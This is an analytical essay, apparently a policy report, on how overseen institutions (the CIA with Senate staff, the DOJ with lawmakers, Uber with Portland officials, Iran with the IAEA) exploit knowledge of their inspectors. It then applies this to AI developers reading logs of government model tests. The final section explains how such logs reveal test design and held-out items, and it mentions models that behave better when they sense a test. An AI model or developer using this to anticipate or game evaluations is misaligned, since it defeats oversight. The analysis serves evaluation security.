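Some of the 15 points are factual corrections. The board had reported that monitoring had revealed a Senate staff member misusing the network in 2009, and it treated the incident as evidence that the Senate staff knew about the monitoring. Feinstein's office replied that this person worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and was on loan to the committee. The correction weakens the board's argument only slightly, because the staff would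 still have noticed a colleague's removal.

Feinstein also denied that the committee had agreed to a cut-off date for documents. The board put the cut-off at 22 January 2009, which would have excluded the Panetta Review, written in 2010. But the committee's study covered the May 2011 operation against Osama bin Laden and used CIA documents from after the supposed cut-off. This weakens the argument that the date alone put the summaries off limits.

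Feinstein also corrected the board's account of how the staff obtained the files. The board had repeated a contractor's claim that someone went straight to the restricted folder and copied them. Feinstein said that Buckley had examined this claim and found it inaccurate. She also pointed out that the board itself twice mentioned a more innocent explanation, the faulty search tool.

Her list also contains an overstatement. She said that, apart from the removals in 2010, CIA staff had entered the Senate's side only at the request of Senate staff and with their permission. But the board quoted an email of 7 June 2010 in which a CIA lawyer described checking the Senate's holdings electronically for the White House. The lawyer said this had been standard procedure until the trouble over the removed documents, and asked whether it could continue. The CIA had therefore been looking at the committee's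 side for the executive branch, though for a limited purpose.

### Whether the 2009 letters bound the CIA

The board's case depended on the lack of any one document signed by both the CIA and the committee. They had instead exchanged signed letters in early June 2009. Panetta wrote again on 12 June that the two staffs had reached "an agreement" on operating procedures, but neither inquiry could find a signed copy.

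Brennan wrote as though an agreement existed. In his letter to Feinstein of 27 January 2014, which the CIA (2023) later released, he referred to "the agreement governing" the staff's use of the network and promised to send her a copy of the "agreed-upon Standard Operating Procedures". He wrote less than three weeks after the search began, and months before the board decided that the two sides had never reached a clear agreement on access.

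The board did accept one obligation, an informal understanding between the two sides to protect the committee's "work product", meaning its notes, drafts and messages. On this view, CIA staff could search the Senate's drive as long as they looked only for CIA documents. VICE News reported that Darrin Hostetler, a CIA lawyer it identified as one of those behind the search, understood the agreement the same way.

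But Panetta had promised to restrict access to the drive itself, not just to certain files on it. His wording is closer to Feinstein's position than to the board's, although it does not fully support Buckley's. The three people who entered the drive were CIA technicians, whom the letter allowed in, and Panetta did not list the purposes for which they could enter. Buckley's office inferred a limit on purpose from the reason for giving technicians access.

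The clearest breach came after the technicians entered the drive. In their letter, Feinstein and Bond had barred the technicians from copying information from the system or sharing it with other CIA personnel without the committee's authorisation. In his reply, Panetta asked for wider access to the rest of the network but did not object to this condition. In January 2014, without the committee's authorisation, the technicians took screenshots of its folder for the lawyers and told them what the folder contained.

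The board had a better point about emergencies, since the letters set out no procedure for a suspected breach. Panetta had written only that the two staffs "can" resolve any remaining security concerns between them. Contrary to Feinstein's claim, this does not expressly forbid the CIA from acting alone, but it indicates that the CIA should have approached the Senate staff. The two staffs had settled the dispute over the privileged spreadsheet this way in April 2013.

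The letters bound the CIA in the ordinary sense that its director had made a promise and the committee had relied on it. But the passages that both sides quoted set no penalty for breaking the promise and named nobody to settle a dispute, so each side was left to interpret the passages for itself.

### Consent by clicking "OK"

The board used the login warning to answer a possible charge under the Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept other people's electronic communications unless one of the people communicating has consented. The board concluded that by clicking "OK" at each login, Senate staff had consented to CIA access to their side of the network.

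The board then limited that conclusion, saying the staff had consented "for some purposes, not to include the examination of SSCI work product". Emails between investigators are work product, so by the board's own reasoning, the warning did not justify the email search, the most serious intrusion. The warning covered at most the collection of data and the earlier checks for CIA documents.

Feinstein objected more broadly that her staff could not sign away the committee's rights. She and Bond had negotiated the terms of access with Panetta over several months, and a CIA notice that staff had to accept before starting work could not change those terms. She also said the negotiations had ended with the CIA acknowledging that it would not monitor the committee's computers electronically. The passages she quoted from the letters do not contain that acknowledgment. They restrict who may enter the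 drive but do not mention automatic logging.

The notice gave the CIA a weaker claim to the information on the computers than Brennan later suggested. Under the notice, that information belonged to the US government, which includes the Senate, and under the operating procedures, the staff's own papers belonged to the committee. In September 2014, The Intercept reported, Brennan stressed that the computers themselves belonged to the CIA.

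The best reading is that the Senate staff knew the CIA might record their activity to protect the network. Knowing this is different from agreeing that CIA lawyers could consult the records to find out what the staff had read. The board added that the Wiretap Act also permits intercepting a computer trespasser's communications. That argument assumes the staff were trespassers, which the CIA had not established when it began to search.

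### The duty to protect secrets

The lawyer who ordered the search argued that the law required the CIA to carry it out. The National Security Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure, and an executive order places a similar duty on the intelligence agencies. RDINet held the real names of CIA officers and informants and the locations of secret prisons, so a fault that let users open restricted files would have been serious no matter who found it.

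This duty gave the CIA good reason to look into the fault, but it did not require the CIA to do so secretly. The Senate staff held top-secret clearances and already had millions of unredacted CIA documents. Feinstein said the summaries were no more highly classified than the other papers the CIA had given them. The CIA's main objection was that the summaries were privileged. Privilege is a claim that one branch of government may withhold its internal deliberations from another, whether or not disclosure would endanger sources or methods. Feinstein also said, on the advice of the Senate's lawyers, that Congress does not recognise such a privilege for documents given to it for oversight.

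The CIA also had grounds to suspect that its own search tool was at fault. Senate staff had told the agency several times about sensitive documents that appeared on their side by mistake, and the two staffs had dealt with them together. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to Brennan in March 2014 that Brennan should at least have asked Feinstein for an explanation before searching.

The CIA could have preserved its monitoring records, told Feinstein what it suspected, and asked for her consent before anyone read further. An investigator might reasonably avoid warning suspects who could destroy evidence, but that risk was small here. The CIA's monitoring tools had already stored years of data about the Senate's side, and the committee could not have deleted it.

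The duty to protect secrets also explains the later parts of the search less well. In June 2010 a CIA lawyer had written that checks on the Senate's side should only establish whether a particular document was there. The technicians' first search in January 2014 came close to that limit. Asking who had opened or printed the files and searching every email both went beyond it.

### Five short emails

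The board played down the email search by pointing to how little the CIA had read. Feinstein's office quoted the board as saying that none of the five messages was longer than fifteen words. In his public statement, Bayh called the access "clearly inappropriate" but attributed it to a mistake, not to bad faith or an intention to obtain the committee's confidential deliberations.

Feinstein replied that the length and content of the messages were irrelevant. They do matter when deciding how severely to punish an individual, because an employee who opens five brief notes by mistake deserves less blame than one who copies a draft report. But she was right that they were irrelevant to the committee's independence. After the keyword search, Senate staff could no longer assume that their messages to each other would stay private. Overseers who expect the institution they oversee to read their messages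 will be more careful about what they write, even if nobody at the institution finds anything useful.

Feinstein also counted the two earlier searches in January as part of the intrusion. She was describing the power the CIA had used, whereas Bayh focused on the harm he thought it had done.

### The decision not to prosecute

The Justice Department received accusations against both sides and declined to open a criminal investigation into either. Sources give different dates for the decision. According to a footnote in the CIA Office of Inspector General's report, the department told Buckley on 30 April 2014 that it had no interest in prosecuting. His office's public summary and the accountability board both give 8 July. The two dates may mark two steps in one process, since a formal letter from the department to the CIA's general counsel is also dated 8 July. The department announced its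 decision on 10 July.

The department said only that it had too little evidence to justify an investigation. An unnamed Senate aide told Dilanian that one reason was that the Senate's computers were on a CIA network subject to monitoring. That would have made it hard to prove that CIA employees lacked authorisation to use the computers, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, even if the search broke a promise to the committee. The accountability board later made a similar argument.

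The decision also ended the threat to the Senate staff. Feinstein told Roll Call that she was "delighted". Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the committee, welcomed the news that the staff would not face prosecution "for simply doing their jobs" (Ron Wyden's office, 2014). He said the CIA still had to answer whether its officials believed they could do the same thing again.

### Who answered for the search

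No inquiry examined everyone involved. Buckley investigated only CIA employees, and Brennan told the accountability board not to investigate Senate staff. The Senate's sergeant-at-arms, who is responsible for its security, separately examined how the Panetta Review had reached the committee. He and Buckley agreed not to investigate each other's side. According to VICE News, the Senate had not published the sergeant-at-arms's findings by August 2015.

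The board's assignment was even narrower. Brennan asked it to judge the two lawyers and three technicians Buckley had named, along with any wider failings in the CIA's systems. The Office of Security had carried out the email search, and none of the five worked there. The board could therefore call reading the emails inappropriate, find that none of the five had ordered it, and recommend no punishment. It did not recommend action against the officials who had ordered the email search. Feinstein called this scope "unacceptable" and objected that the board had not judged the senior officials who knew about the first search and approved the next step.

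Buckley cleared Brennan of authorising the access, but the board cleared the lawyer, who it said had reasonably believed he was acting on Brennan's authority. The board interviewed Brennan, but he had appointed it and had not asked it to judge his own conduct.

Brennan recognised part of this conflict. In September 2014 he withdrew from decisions about the five employees and told the board to report to his deputy, Avril Haines, who would consult the Director of National Intelligence. He therefore did not decide whether to punish people who said they had acted on his instructions. But he had already chosen the board's chairman and defined its task. The CIA accepted the board's recommendation to punish nobody. Buckley left the CIA soon after the board reported, and the agency said he had already planned to leave.

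### The apology and the rules for shared networks

Brennan drafted a written apology to Feinstein and Chambliss on 28 July 2014 but never sent it. The draft said Buckley had found the access "inconsistent with the common understanding reached in 2009", and apologised for his officers' actions. Brennan apologised to the two senators in person the next day. The letter he sent on 1 August contained no apology and announced the accountability board instead. The CIA later gave the draft to VICE News by mistake and asked it not to publish it, but VICE News refused. The agency said Brennan had preferred to apologise in person. Committee members wanted a written apology, for the record, that also addressed the staff whom the CIA had accused of a crime.

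The CIA's public position changed over the following months. *CIA chief apologizes over computer intrusion* (MPR News, 2014) reports that on 31 July the agency's spokesman repeated Buckley's finding about the common understanding without disputing it. In September Brennan said he had apologised "despite the fact that we didn't have a memorandum of understanding". By January 2015 the agency had accepted the findings of a board that denied there had been a common understanding about security incidents. Committee members Mark Udall and Martin Heinrich had called on Brennan to resign, but the White House said he still had the president's confidence.

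The board made six recommendations, and the CIA said it had accepted them:

- Before sharing a network with another branch of government, the CIA should sign an agreement with everyone involved. It should cover ownership, monitoring, the reporting of incidents and accountability.
- The CIA's director should order a review of any such arrangement every three months.
- The Office of Security should deal with faults in the network promptly and hold quarterly reviews of its own.
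- One officer should not both run a programme and oversee its legality, as one lawyer had done with RDINet.
- The CIA's Office of Congressional Affairs should advise on any similar dispute.
- The inspector general's office should keep fuller records of its interviews.

A signed agreement would have removed much of the uncertainty that helped the five employees. But the board did not say what the agreement should forbid. It did not recommend that the CIA obtain the committee's consent before a search, or that anyone outside the CIA control the logs. A future agreement could follow the board's recommendation exactly and still let the CIA read its overseers' files whenever it suspected a breach.

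Neither the CIA's statement of January 2015 nor VICE News's account that August mentions a new law or a signed protocol with the committee, though one may have come later. In June 2015 Wyden, Heinrich and Mazie Hirono, another senator on the committee, asked Brennan to admit that the search had violated the separation of powers and to promise that it would never happen again, but he had not replied two months later.

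## What other inspected bodies have done with knowledge of their inspectors

In February 2026, the US Justice Department recorded what members of Congress looked for on its computers after inviting them to read its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. On 11 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi, who heads the department, testified before the House Judiciary Committee. She had with her a printed page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History", which listed files that Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat on the committee, had looked up the day before.

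### How lawmakers read the Epstein files

In 2025, Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the Justice Department to publish its records on Epstein. The department could black out only certain information, such as victims' identities and details that would endanger an active investigation. It released more than three million pages. Lawmakers complained that it had hidden too much in some places and exposed victims' names in others, and they wanted to check the published pages against the originals.

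The department set out its terms in a letter to members on 6 February. Members had to give 24 hours' notice and read the files on the department's computers, the news agency AP reported. They could take notes but not make electronic copies, and their staff could not see the files. Reading began on 9 February in a department building with four computers. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, said the department had created a separate login and password for each member, according to CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*.

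Jayapal went on the Tuesday morning. In Lybrand, Grayer and Raju's *House speaker condemns Trump Justice Department monitoring of lawmakers' Epstein document review*, a CNN report, she described how a department employee logged her in. Staff stayed in the room throughout, and at one point one sat directly behind her with a view of her screen. Members could not bring phones. Jayapal could bring existing notes, but staff told her to write new ones only on the department's pads.

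These limits made each search more revealing. In a letter to Bondi on 13 February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) estimated that members would need more than seven years to check three million pages, even if they used all four computers whenever the room was open. That is about one page a minute on each computer, assuming an eight-hour day. Members therefore had to choose a few files from millions, and a list of those files showed what they considered most important.

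### The page in Bondi's binder

Press photographers at the hearing took pictures of the page as Bondi held it. According to CBS News, the page listed at least eight files, with their numbers and brief descriptions. Jayapal did not know that the department had recorded her searches until CNN asked her for comment. She confirmed that the files were the ones she had looked up, in the same order. In a radio interview, KSJD's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal talks about AG Pam Bondi's contentious DOJ oversight hearing* (2026), she said that the page was only the first of a much longer search history.

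Jayapal raised two of the listed files as examples of the department's mistakes, and a member of Bondi's staff who read the list that morning could have predicted both and prepared an explanation for each. One was an email exchange between Epstein and an Emirati sultan, whose address the department had blacked out. The other was an email with the subject line "Epstein victim list", which named dozens of people and had been published by the department with few redactions.

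Bondi does not appear to have gained much from the list of searches. When Jayapal asked her to apologise to Epstein's victims for exposing their personal information, she criticised her predecessor, Merrick Garland, and said she would not "get in the gutter for her theatrics". The binder holding the list also contained material for attacking the committee's Democrats, such as crime statistics from their districts, according to Courthouse News' *GOP leaders split on Bondi's use of lawmaker Epstein files search history*. Thomas Massie, a Republican who co-wrote the transparency law, thought the department hoped to find "some line of attack" in members' searches. He also offered a more charitable explanation, that the department wanted to help members find the most popular documents, but said Bondi's use of the list at the hearing undercut that explanation.

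Jayapal suspected that the department had planned this from the start, pointing out that it opened the files to members only two days before the hearing. She also told reporters that the logins carried members' names, which she took as a sign that the department "intended to look at our search history", according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats want investigation of Bondi's 'spying' on lawmakers' Epstein search history*. Named logins are weak evidence of a plan, since organisations commonly use them for sensitive databases. How quickly her history reached Bondi is better evidence that somebody saw its value. Someone retrieved it, printed it and put it in the binder in the about 23 hours between Jayapal's visit and the hearing.

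### The department's explanation

The department confirmed that it logged every search and said it did so "to protect against the release of victim information". That purpose is reasonable, since members were reading the names of victims whom the law protected, and if a name had leaked, the department could have checked who had opened the file. Logins in members' own names would serve that purpose too.

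But the explanation covers only why the department collected the records, and perhaps why it would use them to trace a leak. The department did not say in its statement that a leak had occurred, or why the attorney general needed one member's searches at a hearing. When Jayapal and two other senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised such questions in their letter of 13 February, a spokesperson sent the same statement again, according to Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"*.

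The lawmakers also accused the department of misleading them about what it would record. In February they quoted its invitation, in which the department said it would "keep a log of the dates and times of all members' reviews". In a second letter, on 19 March, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote that the department had promised to track only the time and duration of each visit.

The March version overstates what the department had written. In the quoted sentence, the department announced one kind of record but did not rule out others. The lawmakers' complaint is still fair, because a reader told about a log of dates and times would not expect a second log of every search. Nancy Mace, a Republican representative, said she had discovered while using the system that it tagged every document members searched for, opened or reviewed. The department could have told members this by adding a sentence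 to the invitation.

The Senate committee was in a stronger position in 2009 than the House members were in 2026, because it had Leon Panetta's written promise to restrict access to its drive, while they had only the department's description of its own procedure. But the CIA had shown Senate staff a monitoring warning at every login, and neither the lawmakers nor the department mentioned such a warning in 2026.

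### Reactions in Congress

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House and a close ally of President Trump, at first called the allegation "unsubstantiated". Jayapal phoned him to say the list was real. On 12 February he told reporters that members should be able to read the files at their own speed and discretion, and added, "I don't think it's appropriate for anybody to be tracking that." He also said he was sure it had been "an oversight", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An oversight might explain why the department's software recorded searches by default, but it is less likely to explain a printed list with a member's name at the top.

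Other senior Republicans defended Bondi. Darrell Issa, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, told Courthouse News that he saw no problem in her having the material "in order to answer questions". Jayapal objected to Bondi using it for that purpose. Witnesses normally try to predict the questions, and committees often tell them the subject in advance, but then the committee chooses what to reveal. Jayapal had not made that choice, and other members who had used the computers now had to assume that the department knew what they had read.

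Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, replied that it was "pretty rich" to complain about Bondi after Jack Smith, a former special counsel, had obtained Republican senators' call records from around the time of the 2021 Capitol riot. Jordan accused Bondi's critics of inconsistency but did not say that the tracking was proper.

The Democrats relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, which protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work. They cited a 2007 appeals court decision about a search of a congressman's office, in which the court reasoned that knowing what Congress is looking at can "provide clues as to what Congress is doing". That reasoning fits Jayapal's case well, but the facts differ because she was using the department's computers to read its files. A court might decide that the clause does not stop an agency from recording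 activity on its own system.

### Demands for unmonitored access

In February the three Democrats asked the department to stop tracking members and to meet them by 20 February to design a new process. They wanted computers in the Capitol complex and access for selected committee staff. They also asked five questions, including whose searches the department had tracked, how it had used the information at the hearing and how long it would keep that information.

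According to their second letter, the department had not worked with them on a new process by 19 March. They now demanded that no searches or communications be recorded "under any circumstances". They also alleged that staff had kept records of members' handwritten notes. The only evidence of monitoring they cited was the list of Jayapal's files, which has nothing to do with notes.

A complete ban would have removed the protection the department said it needed. The lawmakers offered to help ensure that only members and authorised staff could enter the room, but this would not have shown who leaked a victim's name. A log kept by a House official and opened only after a leak could have met both concerns. Neither side proposed one in the published letters and statements.

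Trump dismissed Bondi in April 2026, partly because he was dissatisfied with the Epstein matter, according to *US Justice Dept watchdog to review release of Epstein files* (2026). That report was about a new audit by the department's inspector general, whom Raskin had asked in February to investigate what he called "spying". DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance* lists the audit's subjects as how the department found, redacted and released the files, and how it handled problems after publication. The list does not include the logging of lawmakers' searches, though the office left room to add other issues.

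The wider dispute continued into November, when the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised how the administration had released the files, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). Later that month, House Democrats accused Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, of obstructing their oversight, and the department rejected the accusation, as Raw Story reported in *'Shameful': DOJ lashes out after Todd Blanche accused of Epstein cover-up* (2026).

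### Uber's refusal of rides to officials

Bondi's staff learned what an inspector had read. The ride-hailing company Uber identified inspectors and gave them a different service from other customers.

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. City officials used its app to gather evidence. On 5 December an official at a concert hall booked four rides within half an hour, and the driver cancelled each one. The city described the cancellations in an affidavit when it asked a court to stop the company. The official recorded the result accurately but could not have known the cause, since drivers also cancel on ordinary passengers.

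The explanation came more than two years later, in March 2017, when The New York Times revealed that Uber had a tool called Greyball, which used data from the app and other techniques to identify officials and avoid them. The company had used such methods in cities including Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in countries including Australia, China and South Korea. Four current and former employees anonymously described the tool to the newspaper and provided documents.

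Greyball was part of an Uber programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service". Uber had created the programme to exclude people it thought were misusing or targeting its service, and its lawyers had approved it. A company has good reasons to keep out fraudulent or dangerous customers, but Uber also used the programme to avoid inspection, by treating officials who were checking for unlicensed rides as people who were breaking its terms.

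Portland's Bureau of Transportation then investigated. Its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city traced to government officials. Between 5 and 19 December 2014, Uber refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. It stopped operating in the city on 21 December, as part of the court case, and returned with a permit on 24 April 2015. Company documents indicated that it removed the tags that day.

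The city also wanted to know whether Uber had continued to evade inspection after it became legal. By then, officers were regularly booking rides as customers to observe the driver and check the driver's papers and the vehicle. Officials recognised that a company with a tool like Greyball could now accept an officer's booking and send its best and most experienced driver, which would be subtler than cancelling. The officer would complete a normal inspection, but the result would reflect the service Uber gave officers, which might be better than what the public received.

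To check for this, the city compared two sets of inspections. On the street, officers booked rides through the app, so a company could recognise them before choosing a driver. At the airport, officers walked up to drivers in a waiting area, so the company could not choose who was inspected. If Uber had been sending better drivers to officers, drivers inspected on the street should have passed more often. The city found no marked difference in how often drivers failed or what they failed on. It also searched customers' complaints for suspicious patterns of cancelled rides and found none.

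This was a sensible test because it compared inspections the company could recognise with inspections it could not, but it had gaps. The city asked both companies it was examining, Uber and its rival Lyft, for each driver's average customer rating at the time of inspection, which would have directly measured whether officers were getting the best drivers. Only Lyft provided the ratings. The city acknowledged that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative" and that its findings did not rule out later evasion.

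Portland closed the matter in September 2017 without any penalty, although transport officials recommended more enforcement, according to Fortune (2017). In April 2015, well before it learned about Greyball, the city had banned companies from blocking officials. The ban made such conduct easier to punish, but officers still needed a way to detect it.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors' documents

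The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries' nuclear sites to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. In November 2024 its Board of Governors asked for a full assessment of Iran's cooperation, which the director general, Rafael Grossi, delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to credibly explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations.

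The IAEA also accused Iran of actively collecting and analysing the agency's confidential documents, and said that this raised serious concerns about Iran's cooperation, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*. The accusation became public after Bloomberg obtained the confidential assessment. The article links the documents to years of work by Iran's intelligence ministry.

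Iran responded within days. In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it objected to "slanderous language" in paragraph 60 of the assessment, complained that the agency had offered no proof, and demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation. In that passage, Iran did not describe the accusation or say directly that it had never had the documents.

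The two sides therefore agree only that the agency made a serious accusation. Internal papers could help a country prepare for a visit by showing which sites inspectors suspect and what evidence they have, so the agency has reason to be concerned. But the encyclopedia article is a weak source for the details of the accusation, and neither it nor Iran's note establishes which documents Iran obtained or what it did with them.

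Two other disputes in Iran's note concern conduct that would not require stolen documents. The agency accused Iran of "sanitising" locations, or clearing away traces before inspectors could examine them. Iran denied this and gave a separate explanation for each place. It said, for example, that a city had taken over one location to build a road, and that people looking for scrap metal had demolished an abandoned building at another. If the agency is right, Iran hid evidence, but nothing in Iran's note connects the alleged clearing with the agency's confidential papers.

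The other dispute was about who could inspect. A country can withdraw its approval of individual inspectors, and Iran had done this to some experienced ones. The agency said this made its work less effective. Iran replied that it was using a right under its agreement with the agency, in response to political pressure from three European governments, and that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's Iran office. Citing this number did not address the agency's concern, which was the loss of experienced people. Iran needed no secret information to exclude them, since it knew who the inspectors were and which countries they came from.

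### Preparing answers, hiding evidence and treating inspectors differently

Bondi's list is the clearest example of an institution using knowledge of its inspectors to prepare its answers. Outsiders would find this use hard to detect, because a witness briefed from a log looks much the same as one briefed from guesswork. In this case, the public learned the source only because a photographer took a picture of the page.

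Uber treated its inspectors differently by refusing them rides. This also hid evidence, because officers could not inspect a car they could not get into. Iran also treated inspectors differently when it withdrew approval from experienced ones, although it did so openly and claimed a legal right. The alleged clearing of nuclear locations would be hiding evidence, if the agency's account is correct.

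Portland's method can detect only whether an inspected body treats inspectors differently when it recognises them. It requires some inspections that the body cannot recognise in advance, which is difficult for an overseer who must work through that body's own computers. It would not reveal that a witness had read an inspector's searches, or that someone had removed evidence before any inspection.

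In 2014, CIA officers mainly used what they found to accuse the Senate staff of wrongdoing, which fits none of these uses well. An AI developer with records of a government test might use them in other ways, such as training a later model on similar questions.

These cases became public through a photographer at a hearing, four people with inside knowledge of Uber, and the nuclear agency itself. Institutions that used such knowledge without being caught, or had it and did not use it, would not appear in a collection like this. The cases therefore cannot show how often inspected bodies exploit what they know about their inspectors.

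## What a developer's records of a government test reveal

The page in Pam Bondi's binder listed files that one lawmaker had looked up. A full log of an AI test contains much more, including every question the tester asks, every change to those questions and every answer. A developer that kept such a log could work out much of how the government tests its models and some of what the government fears.

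### An invented log of a harmless test

In the invented log below, a fictional Food Office tests whether a model can help a beginner rescue a sourdough starter, the live mixture of flour and water that makes bread rise. The system instruction is guidance the tester gives the model before the question. A tool call is the model's request to open a file or run a program. Every line also carries the account name "food-office-2" and the same network address.

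| Time | System instruction | Prompt | Tool calls | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | None | A beginner's starter has stopped rising. What is wrong? | None | Vague advice to wait |
| Monday 09:20 | "You are a master baker. Check the temperature first." | Same question | None | Diagnosis: cold kitchen |
| Monday 09:25–09:45 | As at 09:20 | Same question, sent 20 times | None | Cold kitchen in 14 answers, old flour in 6 |
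| Tuesday 14:00 | As at 09:20 on Monday | Plan a feeding schedule from the temperature readings | Opens the wrong file, then the right one, then runs a calculation | A seven-day schedule |
| Thursday 10:00–11:00 | As at 09:20 on Monday | Twelve new questions, each sent ten times | Several calculations | 120 answers |

### Account, address and type of access

A developer can identify the tester from the account name, and may be able to narrow this down to one office or contractor from the network address. NIST says evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, so an address at a particular laboratory could suggest which specialists had joined and which danger they were studying. A tester can avoid revealing this by sending all its requests through one address.

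The AI Security Institute uses a code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test. The code names help keep outsiders from learning which model the institute is testing, but the developer already knows because it supplied the model.

The developer also learns from the access a tester requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology testing models with and without safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reported that UK AISI had the filters against cyberattacks switched off for a test in July 2026. A developer that has to disable a particular filter can guess the subject of the test before it starts.

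A developer can learn more from unusual requests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators may need versions of a model in which the developer has suppressed evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A government tester that asked for such a version would reveal its suspicion that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. Some testers also want to fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples. When the training runs on the developer's machines, the tester has to send the examples there. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that such examples could help people misuse models if the examples leaked.

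### Time and volume

Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, that they do not log or retain outside testers' inputs and outputs. Even without this content, a developer may still have billing and usage records that show when each request arrived and how much text it contained.

The developer gets some of this information before the test starts. Google DeepMind told the institute that it sets each tester's query limit based on the tester's needs and the type of evaluation. To agree on a limit, the tester presumably has to say roughly how many queries it plans to send.

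The length of a test can also be a clue to its results. In its first year, UK AISI was piloting a system that began with a few days of automated tests. If the results were concerning or surprising, it moved on to one or two weeks of work that included manual testing, and in serious cases to several weeks of probing by experts. If a developer saw the traffic continue into a third week and change from rapid automated requests to slow, irregular ones typed by people, it could reasonably guess that the early results had worried the testers. However, a technical fault or a staff shortage can also prolong a test.

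Even the number of times a tester repeats a question can be informative. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. If a tester used it, requests of identical length would probably be repeats of one question, and the most repeated questions would be those on which the model was least consistent.

Research on eavesdropping suggests how much a person can learn without seeing any text. Many services send a model's answer in small pieces as it is produced, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models. They sent 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated ones, and trained software to pick out the money-laundering questions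 from size and timing alone. They projected that even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, the software could find 5–20% of those conversations on 17 of the models without a false alarm. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures, but none of the three kinds the researchers tested removed the risk completely.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used software to sort encrypted conversations into six categories, such as code generation and adversarial requests. It was 76.7% accurate, against about 17% for random guessing. For groups of AI agents working together, it identified the kind of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy. These figures probably overstate what an eavesdropper could achieve in practice, because the software only had to choose from a list of categories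 it had been trained on.

Neither team examined a government test or a developer's billing records. But a developer has more information than an eavesdropper. It knows the account name and the exact length of each question and answer, and it can run similar tests on its own model to see what pattern they leave. With this information, it could probably guess the subject and type of a test, but not the wording of a question.

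### Prompts and system instructions

A developer learns more from the particular questions in a UK AISI test than from their general subjects, such as pathogens or computer networks, because UK AISI already publishes the broad risks it tests for. UK AISI designs its tests around "pathways to harm", the steps by which a model's help could lead to a real attack, and aims to cover every relevant step. A developer with enough of the prompts could reconstruct much of a pathway, including the steps where the government thinks attackers now fail.

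The wording can also indicate what kind of attacker the government is concerned about. When the concern is an inexperienced person, UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. In the invented log, the word "beginner" is a clue that the test is about inexperienced attackers.

System instructions show how the tester handles elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model does not display at first. The Food Office got a useful answer only after telling the model to act as a master baker and check the temperature. By comparing successive instructions, a developer can see which methods the tester tried and which it kept, whereas the tester's report might describe only the final version.

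Good testing practice makes this easier. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice agreed by a group of governments that includes the UK and the US. As a starting point, it recommends exploring with two to five questions, refining the method on 70–80% of the questions, and saving the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The tester should not look at the saved questions while refining the method.

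A developer could recognise these stages in a log. It would first see a few questions, then a larger group sent repeatedly under changing instructions, and finally a group of new questions under fixed settings. The twelve questions that the Food Office sent on Thursday fit the last stage. The questions in that stage produce the reported result, so the tester has the most reason to keep them secret.

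A developer that has logs from tests of two models can look for prompts that appear in both, whereas it could not tell from one log which test items the tester will use again. It could then train a later model on any repeated items. Some reuse is likely because identical questions make it easier to compare models and good questions take time to write. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

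### Tool calls, outputs and repeated attempts

In UK AISI's July 2026 agent test, models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of hidden text, called a flag. A developer with a full log of such a test could follow each command to see how far the model got and whether the flag appeared. It could also learn how the tester had built the simulated network from what the network sent back, such as error messages and the contents of files. Similarly, the Food Office's log shows that the tester supplied at least two files, one of which may have been a deliberate distraction.

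Repeated attempts show how reliable an ability is. The model gave the cold-kitchen diagnosis in 14 of 20 answers, which suggests that it usually, but not always, finds this answer. If the government is worried about an attacker who can keep trying, even one success in 20 may matter, so some scoring methods count a question as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeds. A developer that sees the same number of attempts for every question might guess that the tester uses such a method, but testers also repeat questions to measure how much the answers vary.

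### What the log does not show

The developer's log may not contain the grades. Testers often use a second model to grade long answers against criteria that experts have written. If that model runs elsewhere, the developer sees the answers but not the criteria or the marks. If the grading model comes from the same developer, the criteria also pass through the developer's servers. Those criteria reveal little when the task is to find a flag, because the log already shows whether the model found it. For a long answer about a laboratory procedure, they could show which details the government considers dangerous.

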